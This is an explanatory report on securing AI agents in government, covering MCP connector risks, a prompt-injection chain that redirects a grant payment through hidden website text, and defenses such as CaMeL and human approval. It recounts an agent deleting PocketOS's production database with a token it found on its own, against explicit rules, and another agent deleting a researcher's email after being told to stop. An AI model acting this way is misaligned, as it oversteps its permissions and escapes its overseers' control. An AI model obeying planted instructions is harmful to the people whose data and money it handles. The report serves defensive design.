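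The concept paper also left out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a taxpayer's own agent that contacts the IRS. The October principles cover consumer uses, but the technology is at an early stage. If a taxpayer gives an agent their password, the IRS may not be able to tell the agent from the taxpayer.

### The Model Context Protocol and other people's connectors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. It provides a shared format, so developers don't have to write new code for each combination of agent and service. Someone writes one connector, called an MCP server, for a service, and any compatible harness can use it.

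The harness first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The harness puts those descriptions into the model's context. When the model generates a call, the harness sends it to the server, which carries it out on the underlying service and returns the result.

Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on existing standards, mainly OAuth, for authorization. An agency that connects a payments system through MCP therefore still has to decide what the token permits. If the connector uses one powerful account for all employees, an employee with few rights may be able to do things through the agent that they couldn't do directly.

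Third-party connectors add risk because they bring a stranger's text and code into the agent's work. A tool's description can be false. Suppose a connector's owner describes its address checker as the most accurate one available and instructs the model to include the full case file for best results. An agent that follows the description when checking a veteran's zip code would send the veteran's medical history to the connector's owner. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An agency can reduce this problem by writing the descriptions itself and having the harness reject any field the tool doesn't need.

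An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a trusted tool, hoping that a developer or an agent selects it by mistake. A registry of approved connectors protects against this if it records each connector's exact source as well as its name.

Silent updates are harder to deal with. A connector's owner might change it months after an agency reviews it. If the connector runs on the agency's own machines, staff can hold it at the reviewed version, as they would a package. If it runs on the owner's servers, the owner can replace the code at any time. The harness can store the approved descriptions and stop when one changes, but this won't detect a tool that keeps its description and starts copying data elsewhere. It is safest to assume that the owner of a remote connector can see everything the agent sends it and use any access the agency gives it.

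MCP also has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user. It helps when a task is ambiguous, but it could also be used to ask for a password. NIST notes the protocol's warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. An agency can tell employees never to type a password into an agent's window and can have the harness block requests for one.

### The stolen Drift tokens

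Drift was an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, so Drift held OAuth tokens for those businesses' accounts.

Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, added a guest user, and later reached Drift's cloud environment, where they took customers' tokens.

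According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that might get them into other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that had been connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's tokens on August 20. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

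The tokens worked for whoever held them, so the attackers didn't have to trick an AI model. An agency with excellent defenses against prompt injection could still lose data this way if a vendor failed to protect its tokens.

Narrower permissions would have limited the theft most reliably. The attackers queried customer accounts, support cases, sales opportunities and lists of users. A chat agent might need to look up one customer and record a conversation, but it probably wouldn't need to export every support case. Salesforce customers could also have accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers. Of the 20 internet addresses that Google linked to the attackers, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

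### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software to car rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

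The agent had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete data. A single nine-second API call deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

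Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be accurate, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier output.

Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had unlimited power, but Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company offers four levels of access. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the agent used a long-lived token with the broadest level, which covers the whole account. Crane may still be right that Railway didn't warn him how much the token could do.

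Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. At the time, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

A token that permitted only changes to web addresses would have stopped this deletion completely. Giving the agent a separate identity wouldn't have been enough, because it could still have found and used Crane's token. The controls discussed above would have had quite different effects in the two cases:

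| Control | Drift | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to needed operations and records | Much less data to export | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Short-lived tokens | Little help, because the attackers also took refresh tokens | The old token has probably expired |
| Token tied to a private key | Helps if the key is outside the environment the attackers entered | Little help if the key is on the same machine |
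| Token accepted only from known addresses | Blocks most of the traffic Google identified | Little help, because the call came from a machine the company used |
| Delayed deletion | No help against copying | Staff can undo the deletion |

### What the controls cost

Checking every call adds a little delay, though neither NIST's papers nor the allied guidance gives a measurement. If each check took 20 milliseconds, an agent that made 300 calls would lose six seconds, probably much less time than the model would take to generate those calls.

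An outage of the policy service would be more disruptive. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the software vendor Permit.io, points out that an organization must then either halt important work or accept the risk of unchecked calls. An agency could let agents keep reading ordinary files under recent approvals while blocking all payments and deletions. But reusing approvals brings back the weakness that checking every call was meant to remove, so the agency should make them expire within minutes.

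Administration is probably the largest burden. Someone has to decide what each kind of task needs, update the permissions when the work changes, and deal with legitimate calls that the system refuses. Desai says that access is difficult to define precisely for a single task, so organizations often grant more than necessary. If they instead ask an employee to approve each exception, the employee may start clicking "allow" without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

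Older systems that can't grant narrow permissions require extra work. An agency can put a program in front of the old system to check each request and pass on only the permitted ones. That program needs a powerful account on the old system, which makes it an attractive target for attackers, and staff have to protect and maintain it.

An agency that can't do all of this at once could start by searching developers' machines, shared folders and logs for long-lived keys, then revoke the ones nobody needs and replace the rest with narrower ones. This requires no new standard or central policy service, and the search could have found the token used to delete PocketOS's database.

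## Agents that can browse, run code and call APIs at once

An agency can set up its agent's browser, sandbox and permissions correctly and still lose money, because an attacker may be able to use all three as the agency intended.

Suppose a federal agency funds small arts groups, and a grants officer asks an agent to prepare the quarter's payments for 60 of them. For each group, the agent reads the group's website to confirm it is still operating, runs a script that compares its spending spreadsheet with the approved budget, and updates its payment record if anything has changed. The browser isn't signed in to any account. The scripts run in a sandbox with no network connection. The agent's token covers only these 60 payment records and expires that afternoon.

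An attacker has broken into the website of one of the groups, a theater. The attack could go like this:

1. The attacker adds a paragraph to the theater's website in white text. It announces that the grant program's largest payment now goes to a new bank account, and gives the number.
2. The agent opens the website, and the harness adds all of its text to the context.
3. The model generates a script that sorts the 60 payments by size. The sandbox returns the name of an orchestra that is due $240,000.
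4. The model generates a tool call that replaces the orchestra's account number with the attacker's.
5. The payments system checks the call. The officer may change this record, so may the agent, and the record is part of the task, so the change goes through.
6. On Friday the agency pays the attacker $240,000.

A good current model would usually ignore the notice, but an attacker can plant the same paragraph on many websites.

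None of the agency's controls malfunctioned. The sandbox kept the script off the internet, but it had to return the script's result to the model, and that was enough for the attack to work. The attack required both the browser, which exposed the agent to the attacker's text, and the payments API, which let the agent move money. More generally, it needed untrusted input, access to something valuable, and a way to act on it.

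The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar chain in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, according to Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. The firm hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's files, and sent them out through its own browser.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

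In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into stealing the data. GitHub's official connector for agents combined all three in a single tool. It could read public bug reports that anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

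Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws quickly by blocking the route by which data could leave. That doesn't help an agency that buys a browser from one company and a records connector from another, because neither vendor is responsible for the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

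- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session shouldn't run autonomously. Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

The grants agent shows why "change state" matters. Suppose the agency downloads the 60 websites in advance and blocks all the agent's outgoing traffic. The agent then lacks the full trifecta, so an attacker can't use it to steal data. But the $240,000 still goes to the wrong account, because the harmful change happens inside the agency's own payments system. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) agreed that his trifecta covers only data theft and praised Meta's rule for covering more.

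He soon found a gap in Meta's rule too. In a Hacker News thread about his article, he pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data (simonw, 2025). For example, an agent might read arts groups' websites and maintain the agency's public calendar. It satisfies the Rule of Two because it has no access to confidential data, but a sentence planted on one of those websites could get it to change an application deadline on the calendar, and applicants would miss the real one.

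An agent with only A (exposure to untrusted input) and B (access to sensitive systems or private data) can also do damage. It can't change a record, but hidden text could still make it recommend that the grant officer reject a good application. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but the consequences could be severe for a group that loses its funding.

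An agent with only B and C doesn't process untrusted input, but it can still make mistakes. No attacker was involved when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

Counting by session creates another problem. If the agent saves notes from a website on Monday and a new session reads them on Tuesday, the notes may include the attacker's sentence. The agency has to keep track of which of its own files contain text from outside sources.

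### Removing one capability at a time

The grants agency could take away any one of the agent's capabilities, with quite different results.

| Capability removed | What the agency prevents | What an attacker could still do | Work the agency loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading websites | The attack through the theater's page | Hide instructions in a spreadsheet that a group submits | Officers check 60 websites themselves |
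| Running scripts | The search for the largest payment | Name a particular record in the planted text | Exact comparison of budgets with spending |
| Reading payment records | Theft of groups' bank details | Change a record without seeing what it contains | The agent can't find details that are out of date |
| Contacting outside sites, with saved copies instead | Leaks through web addresses | Change an account inside the payments system | Up-to-date pages and links to follow |
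| Changing payment records | The stolen payment | Mislead the officer, or leak what the agent can read | An officer enters every change |

Removing scripts would give up a lot of useful work for little security. Removing the browser wouldn't keep out all untrusted text, because the applicants also wrote the spreadsheets. Limiting the browser to the 60 groups' websites wouldn't stop leaks, because the attacker controls one of those sites.

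Removing the agent's ability to change bank accounts looks like the best tradeoff. Few groups change banks in a given quarter, so officers could enter those changes themselves while the agent still does most of the checking. Changes to contact details also carry risk, because an attacker who has already changed a group's email address can reply when the agency emails to confirm a new bank account.

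Meta also suggests that an agent can safely switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It could browse first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The harness would also have to stop the grants agent from changing records, because the theater's text would still be in the agent's context.

### Keeping the reader away from the tools

Agencies can also separate the component that reads untrusted text from the one that can act. For the grants agent, a model with no tools could read each website and fill in a form with three fields: still operating (yes or no), date of latest event, and name matches our records (yes or no). Ordinary software would reject any other content and pass valid forms to the part of the system that can change records. An attacker could still falsify an answer, but couldn't use the form to send instructions to that part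 of the system.

Such designs make agents less flexible, because they leave no way to handle a problem that nobody expected. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by 11 authors from organizations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, openly accepts this limitation. Its designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

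*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more flexible division between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the text by placeholders, so it can generate an instruction to display "summary 1" without having the summary in its context.

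However, the quarantined model can return a false value. If the task is to email a document to someone whose address is in the meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can have the document sent to their own address without changing the privileged model's plan.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses that weakness. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible defense he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

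Suppose the grants officer asks the agent to find the theater treasurer's email address on the theater's website and update the contact record. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

First, the privileged model receives the officer's request and a description of the tools. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before the agent opens any website:

```
page = read_website("Harbor Theater")
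email = ask_quarantined_model("Find the treasurer's email", page)
update_contact("Harbor Theater", email)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program line by line. It fetches the page and stores the text as "page" without showing it to the privileged model. The quarantined model reads the page and returns text in the form of an email address.

The interpreter also labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. These labels carry over to anything derived from that data. Since the page came from an outside website, the email address is labeled "outside website" too.

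Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy the agency wrote. The policy might let the agent update a contact without approval if the address came from a signed form, but require an officer's approval if it came from a website. For bank accounts, the agency could refuse any data from a website.

If the theater's page contains the attacker's notice about the orchestra, the quarantined model may well produce the wrong output. But the model has no tools, the program has no line that changes a bank account, and nothing on the page can add one.

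*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as confining an agent to a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but can't create a new one. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low rate of successful attacks, because it doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes an attack. It covers only the sequence of actions, so labels and policies have to protect the data that goes into them.

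The fixed plan alone can block many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined the 144 pairings of task and attack in the banking section of AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan could include every action the attack needed, so security depended on the data checks.

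### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which raises the cost of each task. (Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67 percent, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

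Losses were larger in later tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, divided AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents and also ran industrial maintenance tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks to compare it with their own design.

| Test | Model | Completed without a defense | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, developers' result | o3 | 84% | 77% |
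| AgentDojo with teams of agents, no data policies | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| AgentDojo with teams of agents, no data policies | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Industrial maintenance, no data policies | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Industrial maintenance, no data policies | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| AgentDojo banking, no data policies | GPT-5.2 | No figure | 66.7% |
| AgentDojo banking, with data policies | GPT-5.2 | No figure | 37.5% |

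Stronger models tend to lose fewer points because they write better plans, although Fable 5 lost 21 points on the maintenance tasks. The most worrying result for a grants agency is in banking, where turning on the data policies cut completion by almost half. Garby and colleagues attribute this to restrictions strict enough to rule out many of the tasks. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

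AgentDojo may also overstate how well any design that fixes the plan in advance works. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway. They built 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL was much less useful on them. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a competing defense, reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks.

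A fixed plan suits routine grant checks better than it suits AgentDyn's tasks. But an employee who read on a website that the theater had merged with another group would look up the new group. CaMeL can do that only if its privileged model wrote the program to handle mergers.

### What CaMeL doesn't prevent

CaMeL restricts only an agent's actions, so a hostile page can still cause the agent to produce a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this problem from its goals.

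An attacker can also influence which branch of a valid plan the agent takes. Suppose the grants program includes the line "if the group has closed, suspend its payment". Someone who breaks into the theater's website can post a closure notice, and the agent will suspend the theater's payment while still following its plan.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker can trick an employee into pasting harmful text into the request. If the officer copies in a paragraph from an applicant's email, the privileged model will treat it as an instruction.

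In some tasks, the agent's actions depend on instructions in an untrusted document. If the officer asks the agent to pay each group "according to the instructions on its invoice", CaMeL can't distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one, and a strict policy would block both. CaMeL's developers propose asking the user in such cases, but they acknowledge the risk of consent fatigue and the need for someone to write and update the policies.

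CaMeL's label tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that it marks a variable as secret only if the program changes the variable in a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside its own monitoring, and repeated failures can leak a secret one bit at a time.

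### Newer designs

Several 2026 projects try to repair or extend CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents that are secure individually may not be secure as a team. They asked one CaMeL agent to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. That agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction, which the messaging agent treated as part of a trusted request, so it sent the summary to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

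The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without a defense, 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defense, so the test provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do against that model.

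Garby and colleagues rebuilt the label tracking in a new programming language called LLMbda. Their computer-checked proofs show that changing the untrusted data can't change the probabilities of trusted results unless it prevents the program from finishing or the program explicitly accepts that data. Their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models.

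Both successful attacks came from one task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had accepted the file in advance, so the proof still held and the money went to the attacker. The grants agency would face the same risk if it let the agent take account numbers from groups' websites.

Some old government systems have no API, so an agent has to operate them through the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work by having the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models working without this restriction. It could still click a fake cookie notice that led to an attacker's website, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan.

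An agency that can't rebuild its agent could use Progent, which checks each tool call against rules and works with existing agents. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, tested it with a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, but the task completion rate also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. An attack they wrote to fool Progent succeeded no more often. They caution that this was one fairly weak attack, and that researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test CaMeL and similar designs, as they did with earlier filters.

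There is little public evidence from production use. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES, a related design that labels data but chooses its actions one at a time. They warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. No federal agency seems to have published results from running FIDES or CaMeL.

The grants agency doesn't have to wait for that evidence. It could let the agent read websites, compare budgets and draft corrections, but accept new bank details only through a form that the group submits from its own verified account. The agent would then need no permission to change account numbers, and the attacker couldn't use the paragraph on the theater's website to redirect the orchestra's money.

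## Human approval of an agent's actions

The grants agency could instead let the agent keep its permission to change bank accounts and have the harness hold each change until an officer approves it. That would stop the theft only if the officer realized that the orchestra's new account number came from a theater's website, and an ordinary approval prompt wouldn't show the number's source.

### Approval, supervision and review

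Officials use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, and it can mean approval, supervision or review afterward.

When an action requires approval, the harness waits for a person to allow or refuse it before proceeding. Approval can prevent harm, but someone has to answer every request, and the work stops until they do.

Supervision means that a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in Operator, an OpenAI browsing agent, which required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Supervision fails when the agent acts faster than the person can respond. The call that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and few supervisors could have understood and stopped it in that time.

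Staff can also review an agent's actions afterward by checking a log or a sample of finished work. This takes the least time, and a reviewer may notice a pattern that no single request would show. But any harm has already happened by then, so later review suits actions that staff can correct.

People also exercise control before they hand over a task. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits on what their agents could use and worked out plans with them.

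### Sorting actions by risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They don't provide a scale. A federal agency might sort some common actions like this:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Chance of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an incoming letter to the right office | A short delay | Fairly high | Yes | Review a sample every week |
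| Correct a veteran's address | A missed payment | Low, unless someone forged the letter | Yes, until the next payment goes out | Delay the change and write to the old address |
| Email a case file to another agency | Loss of privacy | Low | No | Approve the recipient and the attachment |
| Change the bank account for a $240,000 grant | Loss of the money | Low, but attackers have a strong motive | Rarely, once the money has gone | Approve it after checking with the recipient |
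| End a disability benefit | Months without income | Hard to measure | Partly, since back pay may come too late to prevent an eviction | An official decides from the file itself |
| Delete audit logs | Loss of evidence | Low, but an intruder has a strong motive | Only from a separate copy | Give the agent no permission, or hold every request for a person |

The agency should judge whether it can undo the effects of an action, because restoring the record may not be enough. A clerk can restore an old address in seconds but can't recall a check that went to the wrong house in the meantime. The agency should also consider volume, since ten thousand misrouted letters could delay an entire benefits program even though a single one is trivial.

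The allied guidance lists resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need a person's approval. It also recommends quarantining any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. That rule would have delayed the insider's request for the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs.

The guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and also requiring a person's approval for high-stakes ones. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

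According to the guidance, system designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. An agent that has mistaken a deletion for harmless cleanup will probably also misjudge whether to ask about it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A harness could have held each deletion until she approved it.

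Each approval should also cover one exact action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's own records rather than the agent's description. If any of these change after approval, the system should ask for approval again.

### What OMB requires for high-impact AI

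For high-impact uses, OMB requires suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, but it leaves agencies to decide whether a person must approve each action. Where practicable, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. OMB accepts that human approval is sometimes the wrong safeguard, because an automatic safety mechanism, for example on physical equipment, may have to act before a person could respond.

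Agencies must train a system's operators and periodically assess them. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate.

OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't take an agent out of that category just by requiring a person to approve its actions. If officials conclude that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses doesn't qualify, they must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

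Under OPM's August hiring memo, an official must independently review the supporting data, evaluate the reasoning and adopt the result before the AI's output generally stops being the "principal basis" that makes a use high-impact, FedScoop reported. A clerk who approves an agent's recommendation after thirty seconds almost certainly hasn't met this requirement. For résumé screening, the official must read the underlying record and not rely solely on the AI's summary, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026).

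Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards. His concern seems justified, because an official who reads every record carefully loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and will be tempted to skim.

After the April 2026 deadline for documenting these safeguards, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described uneven progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. Even a complete entry doesn't show how many errors a reviewer catches. An agency could measure this as part of its required assessment of operators, but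 OMB doesn't specifically ask for it.

### The time it takes

Suppose a department runs 200 agents, and each makes 50 requests for approval a day. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing them takes:

200 × 50 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours a day

That would keep more than ten people busy for a full eight-hour shift, with no breaks and no other duties.

Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess for the time a reviewer spends on each request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions. At those speeds, the department would need 45 to 107 hours of review a day. If each request required five minutes with a case file, it would need 833 hours a day, or 104 full-time reviewers.

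### How well people catch bad requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is how often they refuse clearly dangerous requests.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds per request, a reviewer in the imaginary department would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes.

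The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, its automated alternative to these prompts. Still, other researchers have found that people miss many bad requests.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of those actions. Some may have wanted the extra help, since 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 let it delete the timesheet.

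Hossain and colleagues tested requests that look harmless on their own but not in context. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

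Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
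| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers who had more information clearly approved fewer bad requests. The further improvement from rearranging the log could be chance, because the difference was 10 requests out of 120. Volunteers who see a bad request every other time are also likely to stay more alert than an employee who might see one a month.

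These results fit older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from as early as 1997 on how people rely on automation. They also cite a 2012 study which found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed an app. AI agents make the problem worse because the information a reviewer needs may be several steps earlier in the agent's work.

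People may also check less when the result appears to work. Participants in an early study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often decided whether to look further based on whether the software appeared to work, and a failure could prompt them to resume active checking. A wrongly denied benefit may not prompt that checking because, unlike software that visibly breaks, it can look exactly like a correct denial.

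According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that exploit human approval by tiring reviewers with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

### Two officials disagree

At the Washington event in October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said a "human has always to be in the loop", MeriTalk reported. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department called that "untenable" because cuts had left agencies without the staff or contract support to do this, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wants agents to do the work and then report back.

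Rojas would run agents without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analyzed its networks, adopted a strong risk management framework and put a good buffer zone between its internal systems and the internet. He also wants continuous monitoring of networks and tools.

Rojas is right about the workload if "in the loop" means approving every step, and the Anthropic results suggest that a tired reviewer wouldn't catch much. But his safeguards might not stop the theft from the grants agency, because the agent sent an ordinary request from an approved account. Phogat has the stronger case for decisions about people, which CBP makes often. If an agent's output could lead an officer to detain a traveler, CBP should either provide enough staff to review it properly or not use an agent for that work.

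### Fewer requests, better reviewed

An agency can estimate which requests are worth reviewing by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose a 30-second review by an employee who costs $60 an hour costs 50 cents, and reviewers catch 14 percent of mistakes. If an agent makes a $500 mistake once in 1,000 requests, each review saves about 7 cents on average. If it makes a $240,000 mistake once in 10,000 requests, each review saves more than $3. These numbers are invented, and not every harm can be measured in money, but a rare large loss can justify a review even when a more frequent small one doesn't.

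**Approving plans.** Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Approving one plan could replace dozens of smaller approvals.

However, the grants officer would approve the plan before the agent opened the theater's website, so the plan wouldn't include the planted text. The harness has to enforce the approved plan, as CaMeL does, and request approval again for anything outside it. Checks partway through can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of 48 people, found that confirming at intermediate points instead of only at the end cut the time to finish a task by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

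**Setting rules in advance.** Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that came up. They blocked fewer of these actions than people who had to approve or reject every action.

Individual users also tend to switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file problems involving agents, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval. Program managers and security staff should therefore write an agency's approval rules, and individual clerks should not be able to change them.

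**Automating routine approvals.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode lets read-only tools run without a check. It also skips the check for edits inside the project folder, because developers can reverse them. A second AI model judges every other action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

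In the study with paid testers, this check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. An earlier version blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

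If a similar check settled 95 percent of the imaginary department's requests, 500 a day would remain, and the same 83 hours would allow ten minutes for each, enough to open a file or make a phone call. The extra time helps only if the check sends the right 500 to people, so the department would also need to review a sample of the requests the check settles.

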